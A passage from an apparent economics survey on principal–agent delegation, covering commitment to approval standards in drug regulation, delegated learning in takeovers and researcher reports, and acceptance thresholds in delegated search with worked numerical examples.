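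In the example, suppose she lowers the standard from 92% to 90%. If the firm still gave up at 41%, this would reduce her payoff by less than 0.001. But the firm now keeps going until 36%, which raises her payoff by 0.045. As she lowers the standard further, the gain from each cut shrinks and the loss grows, until they balance at 82%.

The firm also gains, since it faces a lower standard. Henry and Ottaviani show that whenever commitment changes the outcome, both sides prefer it to no commitment.

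When the belief reaches 82%, the evaluator is tempted to break her promise and wait for more data. If the firm expects this, it goes back to abandoning the drug when the belief falls to 41%. The best standard also depends on the starting belief. For a drug that starts at 70%, she would commit to 88%, because a promising drug is less likely to be abandoned and more likely to reach the standard, which means leniency helps less and does more harm. So if good results raise a drug from 50% to 70%, she already wishes she had committed to a stricter standard.

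### Counting the firm's gains

Henry and Ottaviani rank the regimes for society by adding the two payoffs and comparing the total with what a planner who controlled both research and approval would achieve.

| | Planner | One request | Neither commits | Evaluator commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free research, no discounting | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Free research, 11% discounting | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
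| Costly research, 11% discounting | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the firm never gives up and the evaluator waits until she is certain, so the outcome is ideal with or without commitment. The outcome is worse with a single request because the firm stops researching once a drug is 60% likely to be good. It therefore gets five in six drugs approved, although only half of all drugs are good.

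Delay and research costs can reverse this ranking. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the single request beats commitment when research costs are high enough, and that with heavy enough discounting it does so whatever the research costs. When research is costly, the firm gives up earlier than the planner would like in all three regimes, and the problem is smallest when the evaluator can demand least. The evaluator's standard can also be too strict, because she ignores what approval is worth to the firm. In the last row, the planner would approve the drug without any trials.

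This conclusion depends heavily on the planner counting the firm's profit as well as the harm to patients. A bad drug does 1.5 of harm but earns the firm 1, so the planner counts it as a loss of only 0.5. For someone who cares only about patients, the relevant measure is the evaluator's payoff, which is higher with commitment than with the single request whenever the firm has something to learn from research.

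The firm's gain may also be just the price patients pay, which adds nothing to the total. Henry and Ottaviani show that the single request is then better than commitment only if the price exceeds a certain level.

### When the planner should be stricter

The case for leniency depends on the evaluator ignoring research costs. Henry and Ottaviani also consider an agency that takes these costs into account and treats the price of the drug as a transfer. If the price is low, the firm still does too little research, and the agency should commit to a more lenient standard. If the price is high, the firm keeps testing poor drugs for too long, and the agency should commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply.

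Suppose that a good drug is worth 1 to society in total, a bad one does 1.5 of harm, and the firm's gain of 1 is the price it receives. With the other numbers unchanged, an agency that cannot commit approves a drug once it is 75% likely to be good, and research on a drug that starts at 50% leaves society worse off by about 0.008 on average. If the agency commits to an 83% threshold instead, society gains about 0.003 on average, because the firm gives up on bad prospects sooner.

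For drugs that start with poor enough prospects, the agency should set the standard so high that the firm never begins testing. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to put human trials on hold. They cite a study of 1,410 applications received in 2013, in which the FDA put 8.9% on hold and later authorised about half of those.

Approval in these models is final. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds the possibility of withdrawing a drug later and holding the firm liable for harm.

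### A standard that falls with bad results

Under a fixed standard, the firm quits when the belief falls to 28%, and the evaluator gets nothing. If she lowered the standard to 70% at that point, the firm would quit only if the belief fell to 19%, and her expected payoff would be 0.037.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, works out the best rule when the standard can depend on the whole history of results and the firm can quit at any time. The standard stays fixed until the firm is about to quit. The evaluator then lowers it just enough to keep the firm going, and lowers it again each time the belief reaches a new low. She does not raise it again if results improve. She rejects the drug once a further cut is no longer worth it to her.

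Although the rule could in principle depend on every past result, it needs only the current belief and the lowest belief so far. In the example, it looks like this:

| Lowest belief so far | Approval standard |
| --- | --- |
| 44% or higher | 94% |
| 36% | 90% |
| 28% | 82% |
| 22% | 75% |
| 15% | 60%, then rejection |

A drug that has never fallen below 44% has to reach 94% for approval, but one that has fallen to 22% needs only 75%. This lowers the standard for drugs the firm would otherwise drop, whereas a fixed 82% standard also lowers it for drugs the firm would have continued anyway.

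The evaluator's payoff rises to 0.27, from 0.21 with the best fixed standard. About 85% of good drugs now get approved, up from 67%, and the share of bad drugs that get approved stays at 14%.

But the firm's payoff is 0.01, less than the 0.02 it gets when nobody commits. Each cut in the standard leaves the firm indifferent between continuing and quitting, so at the start it is no better off than if it faced a fixed standard of 94%. Henry and Ottaviani's finding that commitment helps both sides therefore depends on restricting the evaluator to a fixed standard.

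McClellan proves that the best falling standard, unlike the best fixed one, does not depend on the starting belief. So an evaluator who has promised this standard would not want a different one just because her starting belief had been different.

The rule also implies that approvals after long trials should include more mistakes. In the example, 6% of drugs approved at the initial standard are bad, compared with nearly 40% of those approved just before the rule would reject them. McClellan (2017), an earlier draft with the same title, found higher error rates after longer clinical trials in FDA decisions. The theory can explain this pattern, but so could other factors. For example, drugs whose effects are hard to measure might need longer trials and also produce more errors.

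A regulator can lower the overall standard without announcing it, by allowing another trial on the same terms after one fails. Suppose a successful trial has to multiply the odds that a drug is good by nine, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If a failed first trial lowers the probability to 30%, a successful second trial with the same requirement raises it to only 79%.

McClellan also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal, made after many Alzheimer's drugs had failed, to drop one of its criteria for a successful trial. That case involves many drugs and companies, while the model has one of each, but the aim of keeping firms interested is the same.

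### How the rule can survive without a promise

McClellan's *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (2022) shows that the outcome under the falling standard can also be an equilibrium without commitment. Commitment seems necessary because, after a drug has fallen to 22% and climbed back to 75%, the evaluator would like to restore the old standard and see more trials.

The firm must be able to pause its trials, pay nothing while they are paused, and restart them later. It plans to test until the belief reaches the rule's standard and then stop for good. Waiting at that point would get the evaluator no more evidence, and approval is worth at least as much to her as rejection, so she approves immediately.

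She does not want to approve earlier either. If she did, a rule with a lower standard would have been better for her and no worse for the firm, so the original rule could not have been the best one.

The firm cannot force a decision by pausing early, because the evaluator expects it to resume at once and so she waits. Quitting would not help the firm either, because the rule always leaves it at least as well off as quitting would.

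The result depends on what can happen after the firm stops. The 2017 draft considers a firm that can only quit for good and an evaluator who can still approve afterwards. If both respond only to the current belief, the firm quits as soon as the belief reaches break-even, and the evaluator gains nothing from the research. If she cannot approve after the firm quits, the outcome is a fixed standard, as in Henry and Ottaviani's regime without commitment. To sustain the falling standard, both sides have to remember the lowest belief so far and expect this equilibrium rather than another. A promise would settle which equilibrium they play.

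Commitment matters more when the firm privately knows something about the drug before the trials start. McClellan finds that the evaluator may then offer confident firms a fast track, with a low initial standard that jumps up if results are bad enough. The jump discourages firms with weak drugs from claiming to be confident, since their results are more likely to trigger it. But when the jump happens, it hurts the evaluator as well as the firm, so she has to commit to it in advance.

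### What leniency buys

When the evaluator commits to a lower standard, she gives up some control over the final decision. In return, she gets more real information, because the firm keeps running trials it would otherwise have abandoned. The prosecutor makes the same trade with naive search.

The evaluator's promise is easier to accept than the prosecutor's. The prosecutor has to charge suspects on reports she believes are fake, while the evaluator never has to approve a drug below her break-even belief. She is glad to approve at 82%, though she would have preferred to wait longer.

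But the regulator cannot find the right standard by ignoring the firm's incentives, as a naive searcher does. If she controlled the research and still did not have to pay for it, she would never give up and would approve at 94%. If she commits to that standard when the firm controls the research, the firm gives up at 46%, and her payoff is 0.07, about half of what she gets without commitment. In general, Henry and Ottaviani's proof shows that her payoff falls as she raises a fixed standard above the no-commitment level, and her own ideal standard is always above that level when research is costly. To choose a better standard, she has to know what trials cost the firm and what approval is worth to it.

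Neither model covers a firm that can falsify its results. A lower standard would still encourage research, but it might also change how much a firm needs to fake and when. Henry and Ottaviani suggest adding a cost of lying to their model and leave the analysis to later work.

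## An agent who learns in private

In the drug approval models, the regulator reads the trial results herself, but a company board considering a takeover may have to rely on a manager's report of what he has learned about the target. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) ask what rule such a board should commit to.

The takeover is either good or bad, and the board cannot undo it. While the board waits, the manager watches for a signal that would reveal which it is. Only he sees the signal. At every moment he tells the board that the news is good, bad or yet to arrive, and the board can't check. Before the search starts, the board commits to a rule for when to invest, based on his reports. Nobody gains or loses anything until the board invests, and both sides discount the future.

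Both gain from a good takeover and lose from a bad one, so they would agree if they knew the truth. They disagree about how optimistic one must be to invest without knowing it. Scale each side's loss from a bad takeover to 1, and let V be the board's gain from a good one. If p is the probability that the takeover is good, investing now is worth pV − (1 − p) to the board. Waiting for good news, and never investing without it, is worth

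pV × λ₁/(λ₁ + r),

where λ₁ is the rate at which good news arrives if the takeover is good and r is the discount rate. Investing now is better when p is above

(λ₁ + r) / (rV + λ₁ + r).

The manager's cutoff has the same form, with his own gain, W, in place of V. Escobar and Zhang assume that W is larger than V and that the starting belief lies between the two cutoffs, so he wants to invest at once and the board wants to wait.

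This example uses the numbers behind Escobar and Zhang's graphs, taking the unit of time to be a year. A good takeover is worth 4 to the board and 180 to the manager. The discount rate is 3%. Good news arrives at a rate of 5 a year if the takeover is good, and bad news at 4.8 a year if it is bad. Without news, the manager would invest if his belief that the takeover is good were above 48%, the board only if its belief were above 98%, and both start at 80%. Silence lowers the belief because news arrives slightly faster for good takeovers than for bad ones, but the belief would take 7.3 years of silence to fall to 48%. Until then, a manager with no news wants to invest. The payoffs below follow from Escobar and Zhang's formulas but are not in the paper.

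Investing on the first day is worth 3.000 to the board. The board would get 3.181 if it saw the signal itself (its first best) and 3.200 if it had full information.

### Why good news has to wait

Suppose the board commits to naive search, investing as soon as the manager reports good news and never otherwise. The manager, unlike the police officer, wants a shorter search than the board does. He therefore reports good news on the first day, whatever he knows, and the board gets 3.000.

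The board therefore has to make him wait after he claims good news. Let τ(t) be the date on which it invests if he reports good news at date t, and suppose he has no news yet. If he holds off a little longer before claiming that he has, he may learn that the takeover is bad and avoid a loss of 1. Per unit of time, that chance is worth (1 − p)λ₀ to him, where λ₀ is the arrival rate of bad news. Holding off also postpones the investment, which costs him r × τ′(t) × (pW − (1 − p)), where τ′(t) is how much later the board invests for each unit of time by which he postpones his claim. He is indifferent when

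τ′(t) = (λ₀/r) / (W × p/(1 − p) − 1).

At the start of the example this is 0.22, so if he delays his report by a month, the board delays investing by only about a week. The wait between report and investment has to be shorter for later reports, because otherwise he would have no reason to keep looking.

The wait falls to zero at a deadline. At that point, the board invests unless the agent has told it that the takeover is bad. In the example, the best deadline is 6.4 months.

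| Manager reports good news after | Board invests after | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 months | 5.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 0.3 months |
| No news by the deadline | 6.4 months | None |

The board can implement this rule by giving the manager more freedom over time. On the first day, he may choose any investment date from 4.9 months on; after two months, any date from 5.4 months on; and so forth.

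This promise is hard to keep for two reasons. The board may know after two months that the takeover is good and still have to wait another 3.4 months, which hurts both sides. And at the deadline it has to invest when it is 78% sure that the takeover is good, though it would rather wait. The delay serves the same purpose as the rejection of real projects in Boleslavsky and Taylor's model, where the agent was also in a hurry. Escobar and Zhang show that the board could not do better by rejecting some good takeovers at random.

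### How long to let him look

A longer deadline gives bad news more time to surface, but it also lengthens the wait after every earlier report of good news. A manager with no news expects to gain less from honesty when the deadline is far off, so the board has to make lying less attractive too.

| Deadline | Wait after good news on the first day | Bad takeovers bought, per 1,000 considered | Board's payoff |
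| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invest at once | None | 200 | 3.000 |
| 3 months | 2.3 months | 60 | 3.119 |
| 6.4 months | 4.9 months | 15 | 3.142 |
| 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 0 | 3.035 |
| No deadline | 3.6 years | 0 | 2.867 |

With no deadline, the board never buys a bad company, but it waits so long to buy the good ones that it would do better to skip the search.

Escobar and Zhang prove that the best rule always has either no deadline or a deadline before the date at which a manager with no news would himself prefer to wait (7.3 years here). If there is no deadline, then from that date on the board can safely act on good news at once instead of waiting first.

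The second form is best when the manager is only slightly too keen. If a good takeover were worth 50 to him instead of 180, he would agree to wait for news after 10.6 months of silence. The board would then set no deadline, a manager with good news on the first day would have to wait only 39 days, and the board's payoff would be 3.174, close to its first best. The second form is also best when the principal has little to gain from a good project relative to the harm from a bad one. Escobar and Zhang give the FDA as an example and recommend long reviews for it.

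### What the board could do without a promise

Escobar and Zhang assume commitment and don't solve the game without it, but one equilibrium is easy to find. The board ignores every claim of good news but believes every report of bad news, because a manager who thinks the takeover is probably good would never want to stop it. As the months pass without a bad report, the board grows more confident in the takeover. After 5.8 months it invests, because a bad report is now too unlikely to be worth waiting for.

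This gives the board 3.135, so in the example commitment adds only 0.007. There may be better equilibria in which the board sometimes acts on doubtful claims of good news, but none can give it more than the 3.142 it gets with commitment. Commitment adds more if the two sides would otherwise end up in a worse equilibrium, such as the one in which the manager's messages mean nothing and the board invests on the first day and gets 3.000.

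So naive search does worse here than simply listening for bad news, even though it beat the equilibrium in the prosecutor's case. Promising to respond slowly to good news does help, and it helps more when the manager nearly agrees with the board. If a good takeover is worth 50 to him, the best rule gives the board 0.039 more than the equilibrium just described.

The board could do better if it could charge the manager. Escobar and Zhang (2019) show in *Delegating Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that the board can reach the efficient outcome by charging him a fee whenever it invests. In the example, a fee of about 1.8% of his gain from a good takeover makes him willing to wait for news. If he cannot pay, the board can only offer bonuses, and a bonus for good news makes lying more tempting.

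The earlier version also points out that the board can use what the manager learns only because the two agree on whether to go ahead with the takeover once they know the truth. If he wanted the takeover even when he knew it was bad, he would never report bad news, and the board could learn nothing from him, whatever rule it set about timing.

### When the agent decides that the search is over

The manager could talk, but the board decided when to act. In *Delegated Learning and Non-Credible Communication* (McCrory and Pourbabaee, 2020), the agent decides when to stop learning, and the principal then decides only what to do. One example is a researcher at a large firm who studies an idea and eventually hands it to his manager.

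The idea is good (θ = 1) or bad (θ = 0), and the manager chooses an action a, which we can think of as the share of a development budget that she commits to it. Her loss is (a − θ)², so her best action equals her belief that the idea is good. The researcher gets

κ − (a − b − θ)².

Here κ is the agent's private benefit from delivering the idea, and his bias b is how much higher an action he wants than the principal does at any given belief. Evidence reaches him as a continuous, noisy stream that she can't see. He is impatient, but she doesn't mind waiting at all, so in her first best, research would continue until the truth was practically certain, and her loss would be zero.

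McCrory and Pourbabaee draw their graphs with κ = 0.24 and b = 0.17. The thresholds and losses below come from putting those values, along with their value for the researcher's impatience, into their formulas.

Under full communication, the researcher has to reveal his belief truthfully when he stops, and the manager acts on it. He delivers the idea once his belief falls to 0.17 or rises to 0.83. He values certainty because she will act on his belief, but he stops well short of it because he wants his private benefit soon. If his belief starts between those two levels, her expected loss is 0.142.

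### Why he stops on only one side

Now suppose the agent can't tell the principal anything credible, perhaps because the work is too specialised. She sees only that he has stopped searching, so her action at that point is the same whatever he has found.

If the action is low, he wants to deliver the idea only when he thinks it is bad, because she would underfund a good one. With an action of 0.136, delivering an idea he knows to be good would give him −0.83, whereas never delivering it gives him zero. So he stops only when his belief has fallen far enough. If the action is high, he stops only when his belief has risen far enough. Under full communication he used both a lower and an upper threshold, but here he never does, because a single fixed action can't suit both a low belief and a high one.

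His stopping point and her action must also match. If she expects him to stop at a belief of 0.136, her best action is 0.136, and given that action he does stop at 0.136. The formulas allow only one such low point and one high point, at 0.739. When he delivers the idea, she can infer his exact belief even though he tells her nothing.

With one-sided stopping, the research may never end. Under the low rule, a researcher who starts at even odds has a 42% chance of never delivering the idea. If the idea is good, the chance is 84%, because the evidence usually pushes his belief up, away from the only point where he would stop. Under the high rule, by contrast, he never delivers many of the bad ideas.

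### Sudden switches

Commitment matters because it lets the manager, rather than the researcher, choose between the low rule and the high rule. She does this by announcing her action first. Without commitment, he picks the rule he prefers and she adapts. In either case, he can do no research and deliver the idea at once, and she then acts on the prior, the belief they both started with.

| Prior belief that the idea is good | Without commitment | With commitment |
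| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.21 | Delivers at once | Delivers at once |
| 0.21 to 0.30 | Low rule | Low rule |
| 0.30 to 0.34 | Low rule | High rule |
| 0.34 to 0.54 | Low rule | Low rule |
| 0.54 to 0.70 | High rule | Low rule |
| 0.70 to 0.74 | High rule | High rule |
| Above 0.74 | Delivers at once | Delivers at once |

With commitment, a tiny change in the prior around 0.30 moves her action from 0.136 to 0.739. Her action drops back around 0.34 and jumps up again around 0.70.

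These jumps occur because the two of them want different things from a rule. She prefers the high rule for ideas that look poor and the low rule for those that look promising, with the switch at 0.34, because each choice makes him find strong evidence against the prior before he delivers. He is impatient and tends to prefer the rule that lets him finish sooner.

His threat to deliver the idea at once explains the other two jumps. Below 0.30, she would prefer the high rule, but he would deliver immediately rather than research under it, so she settles for the low rule. Above 0.70, she would prefer the low rule but has to accept the high one for the same reason.

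The threat works only because her promise doesn't cover immediate delivery. Suppose the prior is 0.72 and she could commit to an action of 0.136 even if he did no research. Delivering at once would then give him −0.53, so he would do the research, and her expected loss would fall from 0.188 to 0.038.

### Which priors favour commitment

The next table gives the manager's expected loss, so lower numbers are better for her.

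| Prior | Full communication | No communication, no commitment | No communication, with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.19 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 0.32 | 0.142 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| 0.50 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 0.60 | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.054 |
| 0.72 | 0.142 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

If she can't hear from him either way, commitment helps her when the prior is between 0.30 and 0.34 or between 0.54 and 0.70. At other priors it makes no difference, because the same rule emerges without it.

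A fixed action with commitment is better for her than full communication at all priors between 0.21 and 0.70. McCrory and Pourbabaee prove that such a middle range exists whenever the researcher's bias is large enough. Just outside the range, full communication is better for her. At very low or very high priors, he delivers at once either way, so the two arrangements are equally good.

The researcher never gains from the fixed action. Under full communication, he could still stop only at 0.136, and she would take the same action, so he would get at least as much as under the low rule. The same argument applies to the high rule and immediate delivery.

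I would be cautious about her gain, because it depends on counting research that never ends as a loss of zero, the same as a perfect decision. McCrory and Pourbabaee justify this by assuming she is infinitely patient, but a real firm would presumably mind never reaching a decision. At even odds, research never ends on 42% of ideas under the low rule, including most of the good ones.

McCrory and Pourbabaee mention a variant in which she also gains a fixed amount from any idea she acts on, and they say their results are qualitatively the same. But at even odds, full communication becomes better for her once that amount exceeds about 0.18, which is less than the 0.24 the researcher gets from delivery.

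### What changes when both sides see the news

If the board could see the takeover signal itself, it would buy on good news, wait otherwise, and get its first-best payoff of 3.181 without having to promise anything. When only the agent sees the signal, the board gets 3.142 even with the best possible promise, and most of the loss comes from postponing takeovers that both sides know to be good. Escobar and Zhang contrast this with Yingni Guo's model, in which the agent has private information before the search begins but all later news is public, and good news immediately leads to full investment.

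If the researcher's news were public, the outcome would be the same as under full communication, and the manager often prefers not to hear the news. But her gain comes from promising a fixed action, since she could do just as well by seeing everything he finds and committing to ignore it. Privacy makes that promise easier to keep because, when the researcher delivers the idea, the fixed action is already her best response to what she can infer, and she has no report that might tempt her to do something else.

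Even when the principal sees everything, she can be worse off if she keeps the right to make the decision herself. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, study an expert who divides his attention between two sources, each of which can prove a different answer. The principal sees where he looks and what he finds but can't tell him where to look. She can either leave the decision to him entirely or keep the right to interrupt and decide for herself.

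The right to interrupt protects her from research that continues after she is confident enough to act. But an expert who expects an interruption may switch to a source that is less useful to her. When their interests are close, this switch can hurt her more than the delays would, and for some starting beliefs she does better to give up the right. She should keep it if their interests are far enough apart, because the threat of interruption then doesn't change where he looks.

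## Choosing among many candidates: acceptance rules fixed in advance

A principal often wants the best of several options, but the agent who has seen them all shows her only one. Suppose an employer asks a recruiter to fill a post. The recruiter interviews two candidates and proposes one. The employer then learns what that candidate is worth to her and either hires the candidate or leaves the post empty.

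Suppose the two candidates' values to her are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and an empty post is worth 0. The recruiter has his own favourite, for reasons unrelated to hers, and gets nothing if she hires nobody.

If the employer could see both candidates, she would hire the better one, who is worth 0.667 on average. This is her first-best payoff, which equals her full-information payoff here because looking takes no time.

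Without commitment, she hires whoever the recruiter proposes, since anyone is better than an empty post. He knows this and proposes his favourite. From her point of view that is a random candidate, worth 0.50 on average.

Now suppose she announces in advance that she will reject anyone worth less than t. The recruiter proposes his favourite among the candidates who meet this bar. Both fall short with probability t², so she hires someone with probability 1 − t², and that person is worth (1 + t)/2 on average. Her payoff is

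(1 − t²)(1 + t)/2.

The slope of this expression is (1 − 3t)(1 + t)/2, which is zero at t = 1/3. With that bar, she hires someone with probability 8/9 and the hire is worth 2/3 on average, so her payoff is 0.593. Announcing this bar closes a little over half of the gap between 0.50 and the first best.

The gain comes from the four cases in nine where exactly one candidate meets the bar. Without the rule, the recruiter would propose the weaker candidate in half of those cases, giving her 1/6 on average instead of 2/3. Preventing this adds 0.111 to her payoff. In one case in nine, neither candidate meets the bar and the post stays empty, which lowers her payoff by 0.019.

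Those empty posts make the promise hard to keep. When the recruiter brings her someone worth 0.3, she would rather hire that person than hire nobody. But if he expects her to do so, he goes back to proposing his favourite.

So here she benefits from promising to be stricter than she will later want to be. Naive search and the lenient approval standard were promises to be less strict, because the police officer and the drug company responded to strictness by spoiling the search or abandoning it. The recruiter has already finished searching, so he can only hold back a good candidate, and he gains from that only if she will accept a worse one.

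The principal's rule matters more when the agent has more candidates to choose from. With ten candidates, the best acceptance threshold is 0.725, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.828, compared with a first best of 0.909. Without commitment, she still gets 0.50.

### Half of the first best

In this example, the employer knew that the recruiter's tastes were unrelated to hers. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) show in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that a single bar, set without knowing anything about the recruiter's tastes, can guarantee her at least half of her first best whatever those tastes are. To set it, she needs to know how many options he examines and how her own values vary.

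Their argument uses a result called the prophet inequality. A gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. According to the inequality, the gambler can get at least half as much as the prophet on average by taking the first prize above a suitable threshold.

The agent proposes his favourite option among those that meet the principal's bar. A gambler who is offered the options in the agent's order of preference, and takes the first that meets the bar, ends up with the same one. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so the principal's guarantee holds whatever the agent's tastes.

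The proof uses each option's excess, which is the amount by which the option beats the bar t, or zero if it falls short. Let e be the sum of the options' expected excesses, and let p be the probability that at least one option meets the bar. The best option is worth at most the bar plus the sum of the excesses, so the first best is at most t + e.

The principal gets at least t whenever some option meets the bar, which contributes pt to her payoff. She also collects an option's excess for certain when no other option meets the bar, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. The chance that all the others fall short is at least 1 − p, and it does not depend on how good the option itself is. Her payoff is therefore at least

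pt + (1 − p)e.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg set the bar so that p is one half, which makes this expression exactly half of t + e. (If particular values have positive probability, she may also have to specify whether an option exactly at the bar passes.) *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the bar so that t equals e. She then gets at least t, and the first best is at most 2t.

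Both bars have the same guarantee, but they perform very differently when there are two candidates. The table shows the employer's payoff for three kinds of recruiter.

| Recruiter's tastes | No commitment | Best bar for those tastes | Payoff with the best bar | Payoff with t = e (bar of 0.382) | Payoff with p = 1/2 (bar of 0.707) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as hers | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.431 |
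| Unrelated to hers | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.593 | 0.590 | 0.427 |
| Opposite to hers | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.552 | 0.551 | 0.423 |

The bar of 0.707 meets the theorem's worst-case guarantee, which is half of 0.667, or 0.333. But unless the recruiter's tastes are opposed to hers, she would do better with no rule at all, so the guarantee is little help in choosing a rule for ordinary cases. The bar of 0.382 is nearly as good as the best one in the last two rows, and she can calculate it without knowing which row applies.

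The best bar rises as the recruiter's tastes move away from hers. This fits a finding by Bengt Holmström, whose work in the 1970s started the literature on delegation. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises his finding as the principle that an agent should have more discretion the more closely his preferences match the principal's.

No fixed rule can guarantee the employer more than half of what she would get if she could see every candidate. Suppose candidate A is certainly worth 1, while candidate B is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The recruiter much prefers A. If the employer could see both, she would get 1.99 on average. If her rule allows A, the recruiter always proposes A and she gets 1. If it excludes A, she gets 1 on average from B. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove the limit with a similar example in which all the options come from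 the same distribution.

More complicated procedures, such as asking for a shortlist or a report on every candidate, don't help the principal. For any such procedure, she could instead list the outcomes it might lead to and accept a proposal only if it is on the list. The agent would then propose the same outcome the procedure would have produced.

If the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers and all the options come from the same continuous distribution, the guarantee rises from 50% to about 63%. If she can also see how much he likes his proposal, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows. She achieves this by setting a higher bar for options he likes more. The agent would propose those first, so they correspond to the gambler's early prizes. The gambler should accept an early prize only if it is very good.

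### When looking costs something

Sometimes both sides know the options and what each would be worth, but not which are feasible. For example, a regulator may know the standard ways to structure a merger but not which would work for the companies involved. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the agent pays to find out, and that the principal also counts the agent's costs as a loss.

Suppose option A is worth 10 to the principal and has a 50% chance of being feasible, while option B is worth 12 and has a 10% chance. Each check costs 1. Finding a feasible option like A takes two checks on average, and finding one like B takes ten, so after checking costs A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 12 − 10 = 2. In general, an option's score is its value − (cost of checking it ÷ its chance of being feasible). If the principal searched herself, she would check options from the highest score down and stop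 at the first feasible one.

The agent ranks the options by a similar score based on his own payoffs. The principal can still secure half of her first best, net of costs, if she applies the bar to her score instead of to the option's value. With a bar of 5, she would reject B even after he had shown that it was feasible and worth 12 to her, because accepting it would encourage him to spend money on long shots. If he can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

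These results assume that the principal can see a proposal's value at no cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), she has to pay to learn it, and the agent may lie. No rule can then guarantee her a fixed share of the best option's value, so the paper compares simple rules with the best rule available to her.

The principal can inspect the agent's proposal and accept it if it meets a fixed threshold, but this works badly if inspection costs more than the options are worth. She can also ignore the agent and choose the option with the highest average value without inspecting it, which works badly if only one option in a hundred is valuable and they all look alike. If consulting the agent is free, the better of these two rules always gives her at least a third of what the best rule would, and at least half if every option costs the same to inspect.

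The first rule commits the principal to an inspection that she will later want to skip. An agent who expects an inspection proposes only options that meet the bar, so the inspection never finds a violation and she would like to save the money. But if she skipped it, he could propose anything.

### Several options, or several agents

A principal who may choose more than one option can also gain by refusing combinations she would like to accept. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, she may take any two of three options. Two options are safe and worth 1 each. The third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers either safe option to the risky one.

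If she accepts any pair, he always proposes the two safe options and she gets 2. If she promises to accept no more than one safe option, he fills the other place with the risky option whenever it is worth 12. Her expected payoff rises to 4, compared with a first best of 4.75. She falls short of the first best because the risky option is worthless three times in four, and she then has to turn down a second safe option worth 1 to her.

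Abdi and colleagues prove that rules of this kind guarantee half of the first best under a broad class of constraints called matroids, which includes limits on the total number of options and on the number from each group. For harder constraints, such as a fixed budget, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee from about 11% to 41% and shows that no guarantee above about 48% is possible.

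The employer could also consult several recruiters. Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, find that if all the recruiters have the same kinds of candidates, a simple bar brings her close to her first best as the number of recruiters grows. With k recruiters, the shortfall is at most proportional to ln(k)/k.

She benefits mainly because a larger pool is more likely to contain an option above a high bar, rather than because the agents compete. The same guarantee holds when all the agents try to do as badly for her as they can while still having a chance of being chosen. If one agent holds all the options worth having, the others add nothing and the limit of one half applies again.

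### When options expire

So far, the agent has seen all his options before choosing. In a busy market, a recruiter may have to propose a candidate before he meets the next one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. One option arrives in each round, and the agent either proposes it or loses it. He can make only one proposal, and if the principal rejects it, both get nothing.

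Their example has two rounds.

| Option | Chance of appearing in its round | Worth to her | Worth to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1, ordinary | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| Round 1, excellent | 25% | 8 | 3 |
| Round 2, ordinary | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| Round 2, his favourite | 25% | 4 | 16 |

If she did the search herself, she would take the excellent option when it appeared and otherwise go on to round 2, and she would get 5 on average. Without commitment, she accepts anything he proposes. He gets 5.5 on average by waiting for round 2, more than the 3 he can get in round 1, so he always waits and she gets 4.

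She does best by promising to accept only the excellent option in round 1 and the ordinary one in round 2. Waiting is then worth 1.5 to him, so he proposes the excellent option when he sees it, and her payoff is 4.25. She must reject his favourite in round 2 to get this, even though it is worth as much to her as the ordinary option. If she could not tell those two apart, she could get at most 4, and commitment would not help her.

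In a search with n rounds, the principal can always secure 1/n of her first best by accepting options only from the round with the highest average value. Braun and colleagues show that in some cases no rule does much better, so the share she can guarantee herself shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the case they construct, an option is worth 1 to her with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. Its value to the agent is one of n equally likely levels, each n⁴ times the one below. When n is 10 and there are ten rounds, she would find an option worth 1 about 65% of the time if she searched herself. But the agent compares each such option with what might come later. Each later round has a 1% chance of producing an option that is also worth 1 to her and is exactly one level higher for him. That option would be worth 10,000 times as much to him, so a 1% chance of getting it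 is worth, on average, 100 times as much as the option he has.

He therefore passes up good options for as long as she would accept a better one later. She can stop him only by refusing the later options, but those are good for her too. Refusing an option here affects how long he waits as well as which of the others he picks, whereas in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model it affects only which he picks.

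I doubt that many real agents have tastes this extreme. The journal version, *Delegated online search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), calls the features behind the worst case "pathological" and shows how the guarantee improves without them. If she can see how much he values a proposal and his payoff takes only a few different values, the guarantee does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. If he can make k proposals, or see k rounds ahead, the guarantee is of the order of k/n instead of 1/n. If he can make as many proposals as there are rounds, she can get him to show her everything by threatening to reject all later proposals if he skips one.

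### A minimum number of offers

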